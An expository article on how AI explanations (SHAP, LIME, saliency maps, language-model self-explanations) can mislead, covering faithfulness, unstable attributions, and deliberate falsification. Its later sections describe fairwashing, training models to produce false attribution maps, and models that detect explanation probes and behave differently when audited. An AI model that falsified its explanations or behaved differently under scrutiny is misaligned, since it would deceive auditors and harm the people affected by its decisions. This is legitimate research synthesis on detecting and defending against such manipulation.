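# Misleading and manipulated AI explanations and their effects on users

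## What AI explanations are and how they can mislead

An AI explanation is an account, given to a person, of why an AI system produced a particular output. It is still an explanation if it is wrong about the system. It can be a line in a letter, a ranked list of factors, a coloured overlay on a medical scan or a paragraph that a chatbot generates under its answer. Banks, hospitals and courts use models too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, and explanations are supposed to let people check, correct or contest the results. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component.

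In a hypothetical example, a bank's model gives every loan applicant a risk score from 0 to 100 and rejects anyone above 30. Applicants from one district, Northside, score 80 if their income is low and 40 if it is adequate. Applicants from elsewhere score 20 regardless of income. The model therefore rejects everyone from Northside and nobody else. Income affects the scores of Northside applicants but never changes a decision.

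A Northside resident with a low income applies for a loan, and the bank refuses, giving her low income as the reason. This explanation is misleading because the bank would have refused her even if her income had been higher.

In the United States, a lender must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the rejection. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that if those reasons need not match how the model reached its decision, the lender could cite something innocuous when the rejection was based on a protected characteristic. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode can serve as a proxy for race.

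### How explanations are made

Some models are simple enough to read directly. The Northside rule fits in three sentences, and the bank could print it. For larger models, developers usually use post hoc explanations, which a separate step produces after the model gives its output. Many of these are attributions, which give each input feature, word or pixel a score that supposedly shows how much it contributed to the output.

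Three explanation methods come up constantly. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs, giving the nearest copies the most weight. The simple model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), scores a feature by how much the expected prediction changes when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Gradient maps, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), score each pixel of an image by how strongly a small change in that pixel would affect the model's score for a given class.

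To see how SHAP explains the rejected applicant's score, suppose half of all applicants live in Northside, half have low incomes, and the two are unrelated. The average score is then 40. Learning that she lives in Northside raises the expected score to 60, and then learning that her income is low raises it to 80, so each fact adds 20. In the other order, income raises the expected score from 40 to 50 and postcode raises it from 50 to 80. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives postcode 25 points and income 15. These add up to the 40 points between her score and the average, a property that Lundberg and Lee build into the method. But income gets 15 points even though it doesn't affect any decision at this bank. A bank that would rather not mention postcodes can leave out the top entry and give income as the reason.

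Other post hoc explanations use a surrogate model, a simple, readable model that developers build to imitate the complex one and show in its place. The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models give the same output. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write fidelity as 1 − *L*(*E*, *B*), where *L* is, in the simplest version, the rate at which the surrogate *E* and the complex model *B* disagree across the population.

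The surrogate "reject if income is low" agrees with the Northside model half the time when postcode and income are unrelated. In a city where everyone in Northside has a low income and nobody elsewhere does, its fidelity to the same model rises to 100%, even though it still omits postcode, the only feature the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead, because the features it uses may allow it to reconstruct the ones it leaves out.

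In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to calling a model that imitates another model's outputs an "explanation". Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS did not. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions", and for high-stakes decisions she would use readable models from the start.

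Language models introduced another kind of explanation, the self-explanation, which is a model's own account, in words, of why it answered as it did. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) counts lists of important words, what-if statements and chains of thought as self-explanations. A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer.

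If the bank used a language model, a loan officer could ask it why it had recommended refusal and get a fluent paragraph about affordability. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that the model generates this paragraph the same way it generated the recommendation, by predicting one word after another, without access to a record of its internal computation. LIME and SHAP at least derive their scores from the model's behaviour. Sarkar's argument shows that a self-explanation is not guaranteed to be accurate, but not that every self-explanation is false. It also applies less strongly to a reasoning trace, because text generated before the answer can influence the answer.

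### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It can be both, neither or only one of these. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took the two terms from earlier work and warned that researchers often confuse them. "Low income" is a very plausible reason for refusing a loan, since people know that lenders care about income, but at this bank it is unfaithful.

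Readers cannot tell by looking whether an explanation accurately describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that someone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed it. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to accept the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answers.

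Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be measured in degrees rather than as a yes or no, because a complete and exact explanation of a complex model would be as complex as the model itself. They also say that claims that a model is interpretable by design need to be verified.

Shanklin and colleagues add that an explanation must make a definite claim before its accuracy can be measured, and a bare list of factors doesn't. For example, "low income" is true if it means that income raised the applicant's score, because an adequate income would have lowered it from 80 to 40, but false if it means that income is why the bank refused her.

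In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency independently adds 3 units, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-style method splits the joint effect evenly, assigning 2 units to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would cut the risk by 4 units, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

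Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an explanation's purpose has to settle what it claims. That seems right for a refusal letter, and it counts against the bank, because an applicant who reads "reason for refusal" will take it to mean what decided her case. An explanation can also mislead less obviously, by answering a different question from the one it appears to answer. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. "Low income" might be a fair answer to the second question, but the bank offered it as an answer to the first. The explanation therefore misstates the model's reasons even though every fact in it about the applicant is true.

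### Right answers, wrong answers

Whether an explanation is faithful is separate from whether the model's answer is right. A refusal counts as right here if the applicant would have defaulted. The Northside model's refusals can be right or wrong, and the explanation for each can be faithful or unfaithful, which makes four cases.

| | Faithful: the letter reads "postcode" | Unfaithful: the letter reads "low income" |
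|---|---|---|
| **Right answer:** the applicant would have defaulted | He learns what counted against him and can object to the rule, although the bank was right to expect a loss. | The refusal looks sound and so does the reason. Nobody has cause to look at postcodes. |
| **Wrong answer:** the applicant would have repaid | She can contest the decision, and the bank can find the fault in its model. | She spends a year raising her income, applies again with a score of 40, and the bank refuses her again. |

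People tend to forget the lower left cell, a faithful explanation of a bad decision. Such an explanation is useful because it lets the reader see that the decision is bad. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore insist that tests of faithfulness must cover incorrect predictions as well as correct ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about self-explanations, since a language model can get the answer wrong and accurately describe how it got there. In lending, the bank also rarely learns whether a refusal was a good decision, because a rejected applicant has no loan to repay.

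Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, use a different classification, which distinguishes cases by whether someone altered the prediction before reporting it. In their example, a bank employee refuses a loan to a person she dislikes, claims that the model recommended the refusal, and attaches a made-up explanation to hide that the decision was hers.

An explanation can also change what readers feel without changing what they do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour, meaning whether people act on the system's advice. A loan officer may distrust the model and follow it anyway because her manager expects it. She over-relies when she accepts wrong advice and under-relies when she rejects correct advice. Appropriate reliance means distinguishing correct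 advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly, so a rise in trust is not evidence that reliance is appropriate.

### Where misleading explanations come from

An explanation can mislead because the method is flawed, even when everyone at the bank is honest. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear approximation for LIME to find when a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained. Martens and colleagues describe SHAP approximations that give different sets of important features for the same applicant when run with different random seeds.

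An explanation can also be placebic, meaning that it has the form of a reason but contains no information, as in "Your application did not meet our lending criteria." A letter that lists every feature in the application is little better, because most of them made no difference and the applicant cannot tell which one did.

Selective or persuasive presentation is harder to object to, because each statement may be true of the model. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had an income above $3,000, had been in her job ten years longer and had asked to borrow $100,000 less. It does not give her the shorter, equally true explanation that she would have got the loan if she were a man. Language models can produce persuasive wording without anyone choosing it. Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute the appeal of self-explanations partly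 to the models' tendency to agree with users.

The remaining source of misleading explanations is deliberate falsification. Schneider and colleagues show that this can be done easily by computing genuine attribution scores and then setting those of chosen features to zero, or multiplying all the scores by random noise so that nobody can reconstruct the model. They note that an insurer may want to use health data illegally, a company may want to protect its intellectual property, and a shop may want its recommendations to sell more. Falsifying explanations to make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing.

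Of these four, a faulty method involves no intent to mislead and falsification always does, but a vague or one-sided letter could be either careless or deliberate. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, use "explainability pitfall" for harm that the designer of an explanation did not intend, and reserve "dark pattern" for designs that trick people on purpose. They add that anyone who knows of a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern. The two look identical to the applicant but need different remedies, because a better method will not help if the bank wants the worse one.

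### Who makes, checks and reads them

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the usual breakdown of what different groups need from explanations. Developers want to debug and improve the model. Decision-makers, such as loan officers, want to know how far to trust it. People whose lives it affects want to contest the result or learn how to get a different one. These needs also change with the situation. A doctor wants an overview of a risk model when she first uses it, but when treating a patient she wants the reasoning behind that patient's result. Martens and colleagues add auditors and regulators, who want formal documentation that the system complies with the law.

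The bank produces the explanations, and it wants customers to accept its decisions and regulators to be satisfied. It also wants to keep its thresholds private, because a letter stating the exact income that would have been enough reveals part of the model.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) bases its argument on this conflict. When a company develops a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it, both sides want the explanations to be as helpful as possible. A bank and a rejected applicant have opposing interests, and the bank shapes the explanation. The paper concludes that post hoc explanations of single decisions are pointless or even harmful in such settings. That isn't true in every case, since a letter reading "postcode" would have helped the Northside applicant. But she can't tell whether the letter she got gives the real reason.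 She can confirm that her income is low, but she can't rerun her application with a different postcode, which an auditor with access to the model could do in a minute.

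## How attribution methods misdescribe a model without anyone intending it

An honest bank with well-tested attribution software can still give a false explanation. To measure how much a feature contributed, the software must work out what the model would have done without it. Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so the software fills the gap with values from other people's records. The feature's score depends on which records it uses.

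### Two features that always agree

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1. It outputs A and ignores B. In the data, B always equals A, and both are 1 in half of the cases.

When A and B are both 1, the output is 1. The average output is ½, so SHAP divides the difference of ½ between the two features, again by averaging over the two orders. If A comes first, the expected output rises from ½ to 1, and B adds nothing. If B comes first, the software has to fill in A. Conditional SHAP does this using only the cases that match what is already known, here those with B = 1, while marginal SHAP uses all the cases, whatever their value of B.

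| Expected output when the software knows | Conditional SHAP | Marginal SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| neither feature | ½ | ½ |
| only A | 1 | 1 |
| only B | **1** | **½** |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for A** | ¼ | ½ |
| **Score for B** | ¼ | 0 |

The two methods differ only in the row where only B is known. Every case with B = 1 also has A = 1, so under conditional SHAP, learning B has the same effect as learning A. Under marginal SHAP, learning B has no effect, because A is still 0 half the time.

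Someone who reads the conditional scores will wrongly conclude that the model relies on both features equally and that changing B would change the output. The marginal scores correctly show that the model uses only A. But if A is a postcode and B is race, a reader who sees a zero next to race may conclude that the model treats the races alike, when everyone of one race gets a 1 and everyone of the other gets a 0.

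*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) warns of the reverse mistake. If a company keeps a protected feature out of its model, conditional SHAP may still give that feature a large score, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. In the paper's example with real data, a linear model of diabetes progression used three of ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

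Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional calculation but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal calculation is the right definition. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and then, for each applicant, reset up to ten features to their average values, starting with the feature that SHAP ranked highest. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, so the marginal ranking is more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know which features affect the prediction. In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. A biologist wants credit spread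 across correlated genes because a model may use one of them but not the one that causes the response.

Marginal SHAP therefore looks like the better choice for refusal letters, but it relies on inputs that never occur. Because it fills in A without regard to B, the software runs the model on A = 0 and B = 1. Three models whose outputs are A, B and A × B give the same answer in every real case, and conditional SHAP gives all three the same scores, ¼ for A and ¼ for B. Marginal SHAP distinguishes them (½ and 0, 0 and ½, ¼ and ¼), but only by running them on impossible inputs, where nobody has had any reason to check how they behave.

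Recent work has not settled the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to the marginal version. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared marginal and conditional feature rankings on real data. Their rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, ranged from about 0.5 for Californian house prices to about 0.8 for insurance data. Strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, changed rank most. Users may not mind the impossible inputs that the marginal version creates. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that fills in every missing feature independently, which produces even more impossible combinations.

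### The same data, a different top reason

Correlated features also make rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated among borrowers. If a bank retrains the model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest. Each ranking may be right about its own model, but the reason the bank gives an applicant still depends on the seed.

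Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can at once be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. The proof assumes that training can produce models that rank the correlated features in opposite orders. Given this assumption, the theorem follows in four lines, so its practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

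They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. This gives a fair account of what the data support, but a less good one of why the bank rejected this applicant, unless the bank also decides by averaging the same models.

SHAP scores can change with the random seed even when the model isn't retrained. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the calculation five times on diabetes data with each model fixed. Two runs agreed on the three most important features in 77% of comparisons for marginal SHAP and 84% for conditional SHAP.

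### What a score does not reveal about change

A rejected applicant mostly wants to know what to change, and a SHAP score is a poor guide to that even when features are uncorrelated and the calculation is exact. Suppose a bank predicts risk from savings alone. The average risk score is 40 and hers is 50. SHAP scores have to add up to the difference, so savings gets +10. It gets the same score whether saving more would lower her predicted risk, raise it or leave it unchanged.

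*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general theorem about this weakness. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the scores must add up in the way just described (completeness). Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the score it would get on its own (linearity). SHAP and integrated gradients both have these properties. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one.

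The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that some of the comparison data lie outside the range she is asking about. The kind of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near her and another way further off, which is true of ordinary neural networks but not of linear models.

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any number, some model behaves that way near her and has that number as the feature's score. This is possible because changing the model only away from her preserves its behaviour near her but shifts the average, and therefore the score. So the score cannot establish whether risk rises or falls with savings at her level. Any rule for reading the scores that classifies every rising model correctly at least 90% of the time will also classify some falling model as rising at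 least 90% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the scores and guessing "rising" at random 90% of the time.

This worst-case result doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular model, and it may not apply when someone knows more about the model, for instance that it is linear. Because the worst cases could be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For one family of simple curves, they proved that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used the scores to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance.

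People draw the inferences that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model many times with the relevant feature changed.

### Heat maps that hardly depend on the model

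Attributions for images are usually heat maps, and people tend to judge them by whether they highlight the object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this is unreliable. They replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back, and redrew the maps as they went. If a map shows what the model has learned, it should change drastically as the weights are replaced.

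Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. With integrated gradients, the signed scores soon bore no relation to the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture.

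In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the network could only memorise them and did no better than chance on new images. The guided backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit. They also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no model, and found them strikingly similar. Viewers expect a bird classifier to use the edges of the bird, so a map that highlights those edges seems plausible whatever the classifier does.

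*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* was influential, but its conclusions about individual methods were too broad. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the random-weights test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, and its maps highlighted the right object. Whether a method passes therefore depends on the task, so a hospital would have to run the test on its own scans.

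An attribution map can depend on the model and still fail to show what is wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models with a deliberate fault. For one model, they stamped a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other models relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

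When the researchers used tagged X-rays and knew where to look, the faulty model's maps highlighted the tag. But so did the maps for a normal model that ignored tags, which is a false alarm. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the faulty model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map showing only the tag, while the normal model's scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Maps of untagged X-rays gave no clear sign of the fault, and none of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

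Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a faulty classifier, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with heat maps, so the maps made people warier but did not lead them to reject it. Adding a warning about possible spurious cues did not lower the median further. Only one group rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. That group received the warning and a different kind of explanation, which tests the model against concepts named in advance and so helps only if someone has already thought of the right concept.

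In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way of measuring whether explanations can reveal unknown cues, and reached a more hopeful conclusion about some explanations. No agreed test can yet decide between the two. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups, and found no standard procedure. They also point out that when a heat map highlights something odd, the viewer cannot tell whether the model or the map is at fault.

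### When methods disagree

One safeguard is to run several methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against it.

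Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

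Attributions for the same prediction can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a model that multiplies its two inputs, both of which are 1. Compared with a starting point where both inputs are 0, integrated gradients gives each input ½. Compared with a starting point where only the first is 1 and the second is 0, it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct, because each explains the change from a different starting point. Sarpong and Commey therefore want anyone who publishes attributions to state the starting point and the other assumptions behind them. That would help researchers, but a loan officer sees only a bar chart headed "reasons", with no mention of a starting point.

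Researchers often presented attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a language model draws on each word, as explanations of its predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace objected that the weights often correlated poorly with gradient scores, and that substituting very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the existence of another explanation does not make the original false, and that Jain and Wallace had picked the substitute weights one text at a time, without training a model that would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter did train such models, the substitute weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. Attention weights therefore shouldn't be dismissed altogether, but readers still need evidence about the particular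 model before they take highlighted words as its reasons.

Practitioners have no principled way to settle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Participants chose SHAP two times out of three. People may innocently choose a method because it is familiar, but Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, warn that a company can just as easily choose whichever explanation suits it.

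## How attributions can be falsified on purpose

A company that can't find an attribution method with a convenient answer can falsify the attributions. The crudest way is to edit the scores after the software calculates them, but an auditor who runs the software herself will see the real ones. Subtler techniques change the input or the model. They work because attributions depend on things that don't affect ordinary predictions. A gradient map measures how steeply the output rises or falls around an input, and LIME and SHAP use the model's outputs for artificial inputs that no customer ever submits. The steepness and the outputs for artificial inputs can both change a great deal while ordinary predictions stay the same.

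### Altering the input

Suppose a model has one input and computes f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x). The sine term moves the output by at most 0.01, so for practical purposes the model returns its input. But a gradient map shows the slope, which is

f′(x) = 1 + 5 cos(500x)

and ranges from −4 to 6. At x = 0 the slope is 6. At x = π/500, which is about 0.006, it is −4. The output has risen by only 0.006, but x now appears to push the output down instead of up. Somewhere between the two points the slope is zero, and there x appears not to matter at all.

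An image classifier has thousands of inputs, and an attacker can adjust them all at once. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and looked for invisibly small changes that would alter the attribution map but not the label. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the map's focus from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was harder to manipulate than plain gradients, but they could manipulate both. Some of this instability occurs without an attacker, since even random changes of the same size replaced more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels on average.

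Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can alter an image to produce a chosen attribution map. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map matched that of a cat photograph, and another image so that its map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". The technique worked on six attribution methods and several network architectures, and in the main experiment every altered image kept its classification.

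Dombrowski and colleagues say curvature makes this manipulation possible. They prove that when an input moves along a path on which the output stays constant, the direction of its gradient can change by at most the maximum curvature times the distance moved. Ordinary neural networks have sharp kinks, so a very short move can be enough to change the gradient's direction substantially. Similarly, the slope in the sine example changes by up to 2,500 per unit of x, so it can fall from 6 to −4 when x moves by only 0.006.

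Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the attribution method still works correctly. The map of the altered image correctly shows how sensitive the network is at that image, just as −4 is the correct slope at x = π/500. The mistake is to conclude from that slope that a larger x means a smaller output, since increasing x by more than 0.006 raises the output. People looking at a map of a scan want to know which part of the scan matters, not what an invisible change to one pixel would do.

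The attacker must control the input, and both teams also used the network's internal weights to work out what to change. The attack can work even if the developer and the hospital are honest. Ghorbani and colleagues worry that it could mislead a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. But most people who submit an input care about the prediction and not the map, so fewer people have a motive for this attack than for attacks a model's owner can carry out.

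Attackers may no longer need a model's weights to alter its attribution maps. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that uses only the model's predictions and explanations. It blends faint traces of an image from another class into the original, which changed the maps more than random noise of the same strength did. However, the attacker can't choose what the new map shows, and the researchers used a similarity score rather than human viewers to judge whether the change to the image was visible.

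#### Smoothing

The matching defence is to measure the slope over a wider area. SmoothGrad, an existing method, adds random noise to an input many times and averages the gradient maps of the noisy copies. In the sine example, averaging the slope evenly over any interval of width 0.1 gives a result between 0.8 and 1.2, close to the true trend of 1. Dombrowski and colleagues propose a version that calculates the map from a copy of the network with its kinks rounded off. It needs one pass through the network instead of SmoothGrad's typical 10 to 50, and it recovered the original maps from manipulated images.

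An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this and found smoothed maps much harder, but not impossible, to manipulate. Smoothing also makes the map show the network's average behaviour near the image, or the behaviour of a slightly different network. Such a map is probably closer to what a doctor wants, but it no longer exactly describes the model that made the prediction.

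Guarantees exist for some special cases. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) provides one for classifiers that take a vote among predictions based on random groups of features. It addresses a different attack, in which someone alters features to change the prediction while trying to keep the explanation looking normal. The attacker can only change the votes of groups that contain an altered feature. The paper uses this to prove that, if the attacker alters no more than a set number of features, at least a certain number of the altered features must appear among the highest-scoring ones.

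### Training the model to produce false maps

A developer can falsify the maps for all inputs by changing the model. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a developer who discovers that his income-prediction model relies on race. He trains the model a little further to keep its predictions accurate and give race a low score in its maps, rather than fixing the problem. A regulator can check the model's accuracy on new data, but can't compare its maps with the original model's because the regulator has no copy of that model.

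Heo and colleagues deliberately falsified the explanations of three standard image classifiers. In one version, they trained the classifiers to make GradCAM maps highlight the border of the picture, whatever it showed. By the researchers' own threshold, this succeeded on 82% to 97% of 10,000 test images, depending on the network, and accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. They also tried to swap explanations, so that in a picture of an elephant and a fire truck, the map for "elephant" would highlight the truck. This worked about 95% of the time on one network and almost never on another.

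Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed which pixels the model relied on, which would make the new maps accurate. They disturbed pixels in order of their supposed importance and measured the effect on the prediction. The retrained model still depended on the pixels highlighted in the original map, and those in the new map mattered less than pixels chosen at random. GradCAM had also passed the random-weights test of Adebayo and colleagues, so passing that test does not protect a method against a developer who trains the model to produce a false map.

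Comparing several attribution methods helps a little in detecting manipulation. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn, back to the input. The models that Heo and colleagues had trained to put GradCAM maps on the border fooled it less than 6% of the time. But models trained to fool one method sometimes fooled another too, and methods often disagree even when nobody has manipulated the model, so a disagreement doesn't prove manipulation.

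#### A loan model with an extra feature

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give a simple example. A bank scores applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so gender dominates. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is always zero, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision.

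For a woman whose income is 1 in the model's units, multiplying each weight by her value for that feature gives these attributions:

| Feature | Her value | Original weight | Original attribution | New weight | New attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −1 | 0.9 | **−0.9** | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 400.1 | **400.1** |
| Taxes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | **−400** |
| Total | | | −0.8 | | −0.8 |

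Either way, her score is −0.8 and gender lowers it by 0.9, but on a bar chart of the new attributions, the bar for gender would be too short to see. Changing the input would not have worked here because, as Ghorbani and colleagues note, the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this. Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than there are features. Pixels in photographs, for example, rarely change independently of their neighbours. Training determines a model's slope only in the directions in which the data vary, so a dishonest developer can set the slope in the other directions at will. Suppose the data vary in *d* directions out of *D*. Then for any model and any chosen map, another model exists that gives identical outputs on all real data and whose gradient maps differ from the chosen one by a mean squared error of at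 most *d*/*D*, once the scores are suitably scaled. In experiments on small images, the researchers trained networks whose maps displayed the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and a single retrained network produced misleading maps under plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third method.

Their defence is to discard the slopes in directions in which real data never vary. In the loan example, income can't rise by 1 unless taxes rise by 0.4, so the combined effect is 400.1 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 0.1, the original weight, and gender is again the most important feature. Attackers who trained a model specifically to defeat this defence had much less success. For realistic data, however, someone has to estimate the relevant directions first, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one set of small colour images. Anders and colleagues expect this step to be difficult and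 need a lot of computation for larger images.

Conditional SHAP would resist this manipulation too if it were calculated exactly, because it depends only on how the model behaves on real data. But an auditor who wants to tell whether the model uses race or a perfect proxy for it still needs to test unrealistic inputs, and the model's owner can control the model's outputs on those.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite Anders and colleagues for a proof that no axiom-based post hoc method can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. The theorem actually covers only particular gradient-based methods, and Anders and colleagues propose a repair in the same paper.

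### Models that behave differently when probed

The artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use to probe a model are often easy to tell from real ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, give the example of a dataset of house sizes and prices. To explain a prediction about a large house, SHAP replaces its price with others, including some so low for a house of that size that the input is obviously artificial.

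Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models with three parts: a biased rule, a harmless rule and a detector that predicts whether an input is real. The model applies the biased rule to data about real people and the harmless rule to inputs that look like probes from an explanation tool. LIME and SHAP then describe the harmless rule. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compare this to the "dieselgate" scandal, in which diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road.

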